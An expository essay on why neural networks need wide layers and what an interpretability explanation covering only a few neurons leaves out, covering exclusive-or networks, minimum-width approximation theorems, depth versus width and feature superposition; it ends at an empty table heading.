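# Network width and short explanations: why networks need many neurons and what is lost when only a few are explained

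## What wide layers do and what a short explanation leaves out

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple unit. Such networks now write and process text, and interpretability researchers try to explain in understandable terms how a given network turns its input into output. Their explanations usually name a few units, or a few patterns of activity across units, and describe what each contributes, but the networks have hundreds of thousands of units. Whether an explanation of a few units can be true of the whole network depends on how the work is divided among the units and why the network needs so many.

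### Neurons, layers and directions

The usual name for the unit is a neuron, after a loose analogy with the brain. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

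The neurons in a layer all take the same inputs, each with its own weights, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse says they are called hidden because nobody knows ahead of time what their units should compute. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. It doesn't assign a meaning to any single hidden neuron, so anyone who wants to know what a neuron does has to find out after training.

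The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) defines a network's width as the width of its widest hidden layer, and its size as the total number of hidden neurons. Width limits expressive power, which is the set of functions that a network of a given shape can compute or approximate. Expressive power also depends on the nonlinear function φ. Without φ, a stack of layers would only multiply the input by a series of matrices, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so extra layers would not add expressive power.

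For any one input, the activations of a layer of n neurons form an activation vector h with n entries, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one, and the amount of h along it is the dot product u·h = u₁h₁ + … + uₙhₙ. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, but most directions combine the activations of many neurons.

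A few directions u₁, …, uₖ at right angles to one another span a subspace: all the points that one can reach by adding up multiples of them. Subspace projection replaces h by the part of it that lies in the subspace,

Ph = (u₁·h)u₁ + … + (uₖ·h)uₖ,

and throws the remainder away. Keeping three neurons of a layer and setting the rest to zero is a projection onto three of the plain directions. Setting chosen neurons to zero, or to their average value, to see how the output changes is an ablation.

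### The two widths of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, for which the word "width" is ambiguous. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through the network. Each block of the transformer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which handles each token separately and has one hidden layer. Here, "neurons" means the units of that hidden layer.

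Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient example because researchers use it often. The configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a "hidden size" of 4,096, an "intermediate size" of 14,336 and 32 layers. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same three numbers for the 8B model. The labels are confusing because "hidden size" is the width of the residual stream, while "intermediate size" is the width of the hidden layer of neurons.

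| Llama 3.1 8B | |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream width | 4,096 |
| MLP width | 14,336 |
| Blocks | 32 |
| MLP neurons in total | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 |

These neurons are a little more complicated than the formula above. According to *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024), two weight matrices in each layer of Llama 3 8B map the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream to 14,336 neurons, and a third maps the neurons back. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Each sum uses 4,096 weights and the neuron's output uses another 4,096, so one neuron has 12,288 weights. Across all layers, the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion weights.

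Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the residual stream. A space of 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so the 14,336 directions of a single block have to overlap. Features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is French", can overlap in the same way. Researchers call this superposition.

The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so neurons are a natural way to divide up the layer. The 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream are a less natural way to divide it up, because no such function acts on them one by one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction within the MLP block, describing its activations, but not its output vector, as a "privileged basis".

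### Exclusive-or with two neurons

A network small enough to write out in full shows what an explanation loses when it omits a neuron. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear model cannot compute this function. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville show in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), that the best linear fit outputs one half for every input.

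One ReLU neuron between input and output is not enough either. The network's output can only rise, or only fall, as the neuron's weighted sum rises. To separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, the weighted sums for 01 and 10 would both have to lie above those for 00 and 11, or both below. But the weighted sums for 01 and 10 always have the same total as those for 00 and 11, so neither is possible.

Two neurons suffice. Write s = x₁ + x₂ and take

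output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

This is the network in the textbook chapter. The first neuron outputs the number of inputs that are 1, and the second becomes active only when both inputs are 1.

| Input | s | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Output with the first neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

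The hidden layer gives 01 and 10 the same activation vector, (1, 0). *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review that builds a similar network, describes this merging as the purpose of the first layer. The layer maps four points, which no straight line can separate by class, to three points that a simple output layer can classify.

Suppose someone explains the network by its first neuron alone. The last column of the table gives the resulting outputs, 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are correct for every input except the input 11. Since s is never negative here, ReLU(s) equals s, so the explanation amounts to "this network adds its inputs". That is a linear function, and no linear function can compute exclusive-or. The network needs the second neuron, which the explanation leaves out, to compute it.

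The explanation's measured accuracy depends on which inputs are tested. If 11 (both inputs on) appears once in a hundred inputs, the one-neuron explanation is right 99% of the time, and a tester who drew fifty inputs at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. Averaging over typical inputs therefore gives the explanation a high score. That score is accurate for typical inputs, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the network does when both inputs are on.

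The same function can also divide between its neurons in another way. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives

output = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and notes that two ReLU units are the minimum and that infinitely many such solutions exist. Here the first neuron is active only on 01 and the second only on 10. Drop the second and the outputs become 0, 1, 0, 0, again right on three inputs out of four, but the mistake has moved from 11 to 10. The two networks agree on all four inputs, and no test of their outputs on those inputs could tell them apart. What a one-neuron explanation leaves out depends on the weights that training happened to reach. Goodfellow and his co-authors add that training would not usually produce weights as clean as the ones in their example, so a real network is harder to read than either of these.

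The output weights of the first network are 1 and −2, so its output is the dot product of the activation vector with (1, −2). Projecting the activation vectors onto this direction and discarding the rest leaves the output correct on all four inputs. The projection nevertheless discards most of the activity, keeping a fifth of the vector's squared length on 01 and 10 and none of it on 11. Keeping only the first neuron preserves all of the squared length on 01 and 10 and four fifths of it on 11, but gives the wrong output on 11. The share of a layer's activity that an explanation retains is therefore a poor guide to whether it retains what matters for the output.

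This explanation uses a single direction, so it is as short as possible, and it loses none of the output. But it explains almost nothing, because it shows where the answer is in the hidden layer and not how it got there. Explaining that requires going back to both neurons.

### The argument in four premises

Two neurons pose no difficulty for a reader. The worry is about networks with 458,752 of them, and it runs as follows.

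1. The task needs wide layers.
2. In a wide layer, many neurons share the work behind any one behaviour.
3. A person can follow only a few units.
4. An explanation that leaves out the rest describes a different function from the one the network computes.

Therefore no explanation is both short and faithful.

"Short" here means that the explanation refers to few units, and "faithful" means that it matches the network. (Researchers also use "faithfulness" for a particular numerical score, which compares a network's behaviour before and after they ablate everything outside the chosen units.)

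Similar arguments are common outside interpretability research too. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) describe a trade-off between how interpretable a model is and how expressive it is. Their example of a function that needs a highly expressive model is language, because its structure is so complex and so poorly known. They also treat a highly complex model as uninterpretable by definition. This definition settles the matter too quickly, because the argument's four premises are claims that could turn out false. It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for each premise to hold.

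The step from the first premise to the second is the least secure. A layer might have to be wide because its task consists of thousands of separate jobs, each of which needs only a few neurons. The network as a whole would then be too complex for any reader to understand, but each behaviour would still have a short explanation. So the second premise needs its own evidence, and some evidence fits it poorly. On a test of subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents"), Arora and colleagues recovered almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour from about 200 neurons, well under 0.1% of the total. Whether 200 counts as "many" depends on whether one compares it with the model's total or with the number a reader can take in.

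The amount of material is the plainest support for the third premise. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* presents a dataset with 32 short text snippets that strongly activate each of the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B. That makes more than 14 million snippets, which no one will read. Even a single behaviour can involve too much material. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit (the set of units and connections behind a behaviour) as a limitation of their method.

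Offert (2017) puts the limit even lower in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*. He argues that people can picture only about three dimensions, so someone has to reduce a network's internal states mathematically before anyone can interpret them by eye, and that reduction is already an interpretation. His claim is about pictures, though, and people can follow long proofs and computer programs by grouping the steps and naming the groups. People may also be able to follow more neurons when the neurons fall into such groups. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example did, forming six clusters with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

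Taken literally, the fourth premise is nearly always true and not very interesting, because removing any neuron that ever affects the output will change the output for some input. Offert himself grants that the damage from reducing dimensions has a measurable limit. The premise matters only when the output changes for inputs that someone cares about, as it does in the exclusive-or network if someone asks about the input 11. It also doesn't specify how large a difference is tolerable. Gambhir and colleagues count being able to approximate a model's inner workings as interpreting it, and the one-neuron account might meet that standard.

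Someone who accepts all four premises for the neurons of an ordinary network can still avoid the conclusion in two ways. The first is to choose different units of explanation. Directions that mix many neurons may be better units than single neurons, and a short list of the right directions could cover what a short list of neurons does not. The best-known tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a separate trained model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

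The second is to train a different network whose behaviours involve few neurons from the start. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) present an extreme version of this. Their procedure infers a logical circuit of AND, OR and exclusive-or gates from examples, then translates the circuit exactly into a ReLU network, so the explanation exists before the network does. They claim a meaning only for neurons, or small groups of neurons, that compute a known gate. The method applies to functions of zeros and ones. On their synthetic tests, it beat conventionally trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings, mostly where data were scarce or the task suited the method, and lost in others.

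## How much width is needed to approximate a function

The first premise of the argument is that a network needs wide layers for its task. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have studied a general version of this claim, asking how wide a network must be to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The answer depends on the network's depth (its number of hidden layers) and on how one measures the error.

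### One hidden layer

The classical answer is the universal approximation theorem, which concerns networks with a single hidden layer. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, such as a cube, and any tolerance ε > 0. If the layer may be as wide as necessary, some network F satisfies

|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region.

The uniform error is the largest gap between the function and the network's output over the region. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) traces the universal approximation theorem to Cybenko, who proved it in 1989 for continuous S-shaped activation functions φ, and to Hornik and colleagues, who reached a similar result that year by other means. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that every continuous φ works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of cubic units, for example, is at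 most cubic, however many units it has.

Cybenko's proof doesn't give the number of units needed, because it works by assuming that the networks cannot approximate some continuous function and deriving a contradiction. A direct construction gives a number for a function f that has one input between 0 and 1 and a slope that never exceeds C in size. The construction uses units that jump from 0 to 1 at evenly spaced thresholds. Each unit's output weight is the change in f since the previous threshold, so the weighted sum is a staircase that meets f at every threshold. Mukherjee and Talukdar show that C/ε units, rounded up, keep the staircase within ε of f.

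ReLU units build the curve from straight pieces instead. Adding c·ReLU(x − t) bends the curve at t and changes its slope by c from there on. For the target f(x) = x², five pieces of equal length give

F(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·[ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

The slopes of the pieces are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. F equals x² wherever two pieces meet and lies slightly above it in between. With m pieces the largest gap is 1/(4m²), which is 0.01 for m = 5. The two constructions need these numbers of units for x²:

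| Uniform error | Step units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 50 |

Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many step units but only 10 times as many ReLU units. The second ReLU figure is not far from the best possible, because each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend, and a curve with fewer than 35 bends cannot stay within 0.0001 of x².

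Approximating a function of many inputs takes many more neurons. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction that divides a d-dimensional cube into cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons in two hidden layers. With ten inputs and cells of side 0.1, that is about ten billion neurons.

Barron found in 1993 that some functions escape this growth. Suppose f is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency and add up the products. The total, B, is now known as the Barron norm, and it is large for functions with strong, fine ripples. Barron proved that for inputs in a ball of radius r, some network with one hidden layer of m + 1 S-shaped units has a mean squared error of at most

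4r²B²/m.

If r and B are both 1, about 400 units guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, and about 40,000 guarantee at most 0.01. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, though B can grow with it. The bound covers only the average error, so the network may still be far off on rare inputs. Makovoz later improved the rate at which the error shrinks from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)) and proved a matching lower bound. With d = 100 inputs, the exponent changes only from −0.5 to −0.505, so a single hidden layer still has to be wide to approximate functions of this kind accurately when there are many inputs.

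### Deep networks with narrow layers

The opposite case is a network with d_x inputs, d_y outputs, narrow layers and unlimited depth. A first layer with fewer than d_x neurons loses information that no later layer can restore. With two inputs and one neuron, the neuron receives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Moving the input in the direction (w₂, −w₁) leaves this sum unchanged, so the network's output does not change either. In general, the weights of a first layer with fewer than d_x neurons map some direction v to zero, so the output is constant along v.

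Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, give the squared length of the input as a function that such a network cannot approximate. On the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, this function is 0 at the centre and at least 1 everywhere on the edge. The network has the same output at the centre and at the point where a line from the centre along v meets the edge, so it is wrong by at least one half at one of these points. A last hidden layer with fewer than d_y neurons causes a similar problem, because it confines the outputs to a subspace with too few dimensions. Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, combines the two arguments into a lower bound of max{d_x, d_y} that holds for any choice of activation functions.

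Networks with exactly d_x neurons per layer are still too narrow to keep the uniform error small. The output of a ReLU network with one input and one neuron per layer can only rise or only fall, so it cannot form a bump. Cai notes that with more inputs, a network of width d_x reaches its highest value on the boundary of the region, so it cannot form a peak in the middle. In *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, Hanin and Sellke (2017) proved that the minimum width for ReLU networks with a single output is exactly d_x + 1. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the lower bound to every continuous monotonic activation function.

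For several outputs, Hanin and Sellke showed that a width of d_x + d_y is sufficient. Constructions of this kind reserve d_x neurons in every layer to carry the input forward and use the other d_y to assemble the output. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found a way to avoid carrying both. They considered functions f from the whole of d_x-dimensional space for which the integral of |f|^p is finite, where p is any fixed number from 1 upwards. They measured the error by

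(∫ |F(x) − f(x)|^p dx)^(1/p),

which is the L^p error. It can be tiny even if F is far from f on a small enough region. For this class of functions and this error, the minimum width of ReLU networks is exactly max{d_x + 1, d_y}.

The construction packs the input into one number. An encoder keeps the first K binary digits of each input coordinate and strings them together. With K = 2, the coordinates 0.75 and 0.5, which are 0.11 and 0.10 in binary, become 0.1110, or 0.875. A memoriser maps this number to another whose digits encode the desired outputs, and a decoder extracts the outputs from those digits. The encoder needs width d_x + 1, the memoriser 2 and the decoder d_y.

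The memoriser's narrowness would do little to help someone understand it. It has only two neurons per layer, but it stores everything it retains about the input in the digits of a single number. With ten inputs and ten binary digits for each, there are 2^100 possible codes, or about 10^30, and handling them for an arbitrary function takes an enormous number of layers. A narrow network can therefore have far more neurons in total than a wide one.

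Kim and colleagues later showed that the minimum width for the L^p error falls slightly, to max{d_x, d_y, 2}, if the inputs come from a bounded region. The result holds for ReLU and several smoother activation functions, including SiLU when there are at least three inputs and outputs in total. Cai had already found the same minimum for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does.

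| Error | Inputs and outputs | Activation | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L^p | Unbounded inputs | ReLU | max{d_x + 1, d_y} | Park and colleagues |
| L^p | Bounded inputs | ReLU | max{d_x, d_y, 2} | Kim and colleagues |
| L^p | Bounded inputs | Leaky ReLU | max{d_x, d_y, 2} | Cai |
| Uniform | Bounded inputs, one output | ReLU | d_x + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |

The uniform error is harder to control because the network has to be nearly right at every point. Park and colleagues showed that controlling it with one input and two outputs requires a width of 3, where their L^p formula gives 2. *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) expresses the minimum for leaky ReLU as max{d_x, d_y} + Δ. Here Δ is the number of extra dimensions needed to turn the target into a smooth, reversible map, and finding it is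 a problem in topology.

Hwang (2023) proved in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP* that the minimum width is 4 for functions with two inputs and two outputs. The proof uses a function on a ring that doubles the angle of every point, so that the ring wraps around twice and opposite points on its central circle land in the same place. If a network of width 3 could approximate this function, some closed curve in the ring would wrap twice around a cylinder without crossing itself, which is impossible. This result rules out Li and colleagues' older formula for leaky ReLU, quoted by Mukherjee and Talukdar, which gives 3 in this case.

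Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, generalised Hwang's argument and showed that the minimum width for ReLU is exactly d_x + d_y when d_x is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and d_y is no larger than d_x. With eight inputs and eight outputs, approximation in uniform error therefore requires a width of 16, while a width of 8 is enough for L^p error on a bounded region. The exact minimum is unknown for most other dimensions, and Chu and Weinkove do not expect their formula to hold for all of them. However, a width of d_x + d_y is always enough for ReLU, so the minimum never exceeds twice the larger of d_x and d_y.

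These minimums arise because the network must be able to approximate every function on a whole region. But according to *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025), the width needed to memorise a finite data set does not grow with the number of inputs. This is because a single weighted sum of the inputs, with suitable weights, gives every example a different value, and the later layers can work from that value.

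### Depth in place of width

For some functions, a deep network needs far fewer neurons than a shallow one. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives a simple example based on a tent-shaped function. For x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units compute

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T again to the result gives two tents side by side, a third application gives four, and k applications give 2^(k−1) tents made of 2^k straight pieces. Telgarsky's general observation is that adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one function into another can multiply them. Extra neurons in the same layer add functions together, and extra layers feed one into another.

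Applying T 20 times takes 20 hidden layers with two neurons each, or 40 neurons in total. The resulting curve has 1,048,576 pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 neurons to reproduce it exactly. It still needs many neurons if some mistakes are allowed. Telgarsky considers evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, and shows that a curve with t straight pieces misclassifies at least (N − 4t)/(3N) of N such points. For about a million points (N = 2^20), a single hidden layer with fewer than 131,072 neurons misclassifies at least a sixth of them, while the deep network classifies them all correctly.

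The effect also holds for shallow networks with more than one hidden layer. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate with an average error below 1/64. Eldan and Shamir showed in the same year that even one extra layer can matter. As Mukherjee and Talukdar describe the result, Eldan and Shamir constructed functions that networks with two hidden layers can compute with a number of neurons polynomial in the number of inputs, while networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many neurons to approximate them.

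These examples are rather unusual. The twentieth tent curve goes from 0 to 1 when the input changes by about one millionth, and few practical tasks have answers that change so quickly. Telgarsky acknowledges in the 2015 paper that the result covers only a narrow family of functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that vision and language suit deep networks because they have a hierarchical structure, but they offer this as an intuition without proving it.

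For ordinary smooth functions, depth can replace width, but this does not reduce the total number of neurons very much. Mukherjee and Talukdar report a theorem of Kohler and Langer that gives two networks with the same guaranteed accuracy, which improves as a parameter M grows. In d dimensions, the width of the first network grows as M^d and its depth only as the logarithm of M. The second has a width that does not depend on M and a depth that grows as M^d. The total number of neurons grows at least as fast as M^d in both, so someone who has to read all the neurons is hardly better off with the second network.

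### What the network has and what one input uses

The first premise is therefore false for functions in general if it means that no narrow network can approximate them. A sufficiently deep network can approximate any continuous function with layers about as wide as its input or output, or at most twice the larger of the two. The premise is more defensible as a claim about efficiency. At a fixed, moderate depth, extra width improves accuracy, and for some functions a shallow network would have to be impractically wide.

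The minimum-width theorems also assume that each layer receives only the previous layer's output. In a transformer, each block adds its result to the residual stream, so a narrow MLP layer does not erase the directions it does not use. These minimum widths therefore do not apply directly to the MLP layers of a language model.

The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the weights. Mukherjee and Talukdar consider only whether a suitable network exists. For example, the existence of the 40-neuron network for the tent curve is no evidence that training from random weights would reach it. A trained network may need many more neurons than the minimum, and the theorems give no estimate of how many.

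They also do not settle the second premise, which is about how many neurons matter on any one input. In the five-neuron network for x², only one neuron is active at x = 0.1, while all five are active at x = 0.9. With 50 neurons, all 50 are active at x = 0.99, and leaving out any one of them changes the output there. But the same 50 neurons combine into 50 narrow tents, each made from at most three neighbouring neurons, and at most two tents are above zero at any input. At x = 0.99, the output is the sum of two tents, whose heights are set by the values of x² at 0.98 and 1.

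## How a layer stores and computes more features than it has neurons

The argument's second premise is that many neurons in a wide layer contribute to any one behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from looking at what single neurons respond to. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, with short explanations written by GPT-4. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

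The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, and some of these are much less of a problem for a short explanation.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, with no nonlinear function for the moment, and stores two features with values f₁ and f₂. In the simplest arrangement each feature has its own neuron, and the activation vector is (f₁, f₂). Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees gives

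a₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and a₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features. The features still lie along perpendicular directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the rotation loses no information, since f₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and f₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. A rotation can make a neuron polysemantic because polysemanticity depends on where the neuron axes lie relative to the features' directions, but it doesn't affect superposition, which depends on the angles between those directions.

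Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training has some reason to line features up with neurons, but it doesn't always do so. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers. A natural method uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and builds each square from straight pieces, like the network for x² described earlier. Every neuron then responds to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find that each neuron responds to both and may call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has room for both. Chance can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights lead several features to the same neuron, even though the layer is wide enough to give each feature its own.

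In these cases a short explanation may still exist, because a change of axes can separate the features. But when there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

### A definition and a toy model

The theory of superposition assumes that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

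Here m is the number of features, and n is the number of dimensions of h. A decoder is any function that takes h and returns an estimate of every feature. For each feature, its accuracy is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the feature),

which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for an estimate no better than always guessing the average.

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other (their dot product is not zero), and if a single decoder can estimate all of the features with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. Overlap alone would be too weak a condition, because if every feature had the same direction, h would contain only their total and no decoder could recover the separate values.

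Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such an arrangement. Their basic network has to compress a list of features f into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

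I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + Iₘ(fₘ − f̂ₘ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are active. When all of them are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% zeros, it keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others −0.81, so an active feature always disturbs the readings of the other four. The ReLU removes the negative disturbances, and the positive ones add less error than dropping a feature would, because most features are usually zero.

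*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the experiment and finds that even when features are equally important, the best solution may represent only some of them, depending on the data and the width. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the behaviour of their small networks carries over to real ones.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and a single number to store them in. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the layer stores

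h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), while the best linear decoder estimates f₁ as p + h/2. The results for p = 0.05 are as follows.

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| f₁ only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| f₂ only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

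The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, so its mean squared error is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear decoder stays at an R² of 0.5 for every p, because it can't ignore f₂: when f₂ is active, the estimate of f₁ falls well below zero. As Shi and colleagues note, a poor score for a linear decoder therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from a layer.

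If the layer stored only f₁ and the decoder always output 0 for f₂, the total squared error would average p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂ and the ReLU decoder, reduces the average to 2p², or 0.005. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

The remaining error is the kind that the exclusive-or network illustrated earlier. When both features are active, h is 0, as it is when neither is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, but this barely affects the score because the features are rarely active together.

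### How much width each decoder needs

With many features, the overlaps have a lower limit. Welch proved in 1974 that among m directions of length one in n dimensions, some pair has a dot product of at least

√((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

in absolute value. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet this bound exactly, with overlaps of −0.5. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, a million directions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.0156. The bound hardly rises with more directions, since its limit for large m is 1/√n.

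Directions chosen at random come reasonably close. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses vectors in n dimensions whose entries are each 1/√n or −1/√n, with the sign chosen at random. Its formula implies at least a 99% chance that no two of a million such vectors in 4,096 dimensions overlap by more than 0.126.

Small overlaps add up, however. Suppose that k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and that a decoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The reading can be wrong by up to k times the largest overlap. With overlaps of 0.126, four active features could shift the reading of a fifth by about 0.5. To keep the error below ε for every possible set of k active features, it is enough to keep all overlaps below ε/k. The width this requires is inversely proportional to the square of the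 overlap, so it is of the order of

k² log m/ε².

Garg and colleagues' formula gives about 103,000 dimensions for a million features, with 20 of them active and an error of at most 0.5.

Garg and colleagues prove that the width must still grow almost as fast as k² even if the decoder can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. If the layer stores "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions, the decoder can read "cat" along a direction perpendicular to that of "happy", which keeps "happy" from interfering with that reading. But to read every feature accurately, the decoder needs the table of dot products between all reading and storage directions to have values close to 1 on its diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. The vectors have only n entries, so the table has a rank of at most n, and a theorem by Alon implies that a large table of such low rank must have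 sizeable entries off the diagonal. This applies to any large enough group of features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then shows that some feature must have at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so activating those k together produces an error greater than ε. With one linear decoder, the layer therefore needs a width of at least the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each reading does not change this much.

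Sparse optimisation does far better than a linear decoder. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, it finds the one with the smallest total absolute value |f₁| + … + |fₘ|. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every set of k active features exactly from a width of order k log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width needed, whereas it roughly quadruples the width a linear decoder needs.

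The k² is also a worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any one fixed set of active features, a linear decoder is very likely to succeed with a width on the order of k log m, because the overlaps partly cancel. For the random directions above, a standard probability bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that about 3,100 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance of success on a given set of 20 features, compared with 103,000 to cover every possible set. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) finds a similar gap for the simpler task of identifying which features are active. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a layer of n dimensions can handle about √n active features in every combination, and about n in almost all combinations.

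| Decoder | Sets of k active features covered | Order of the width needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
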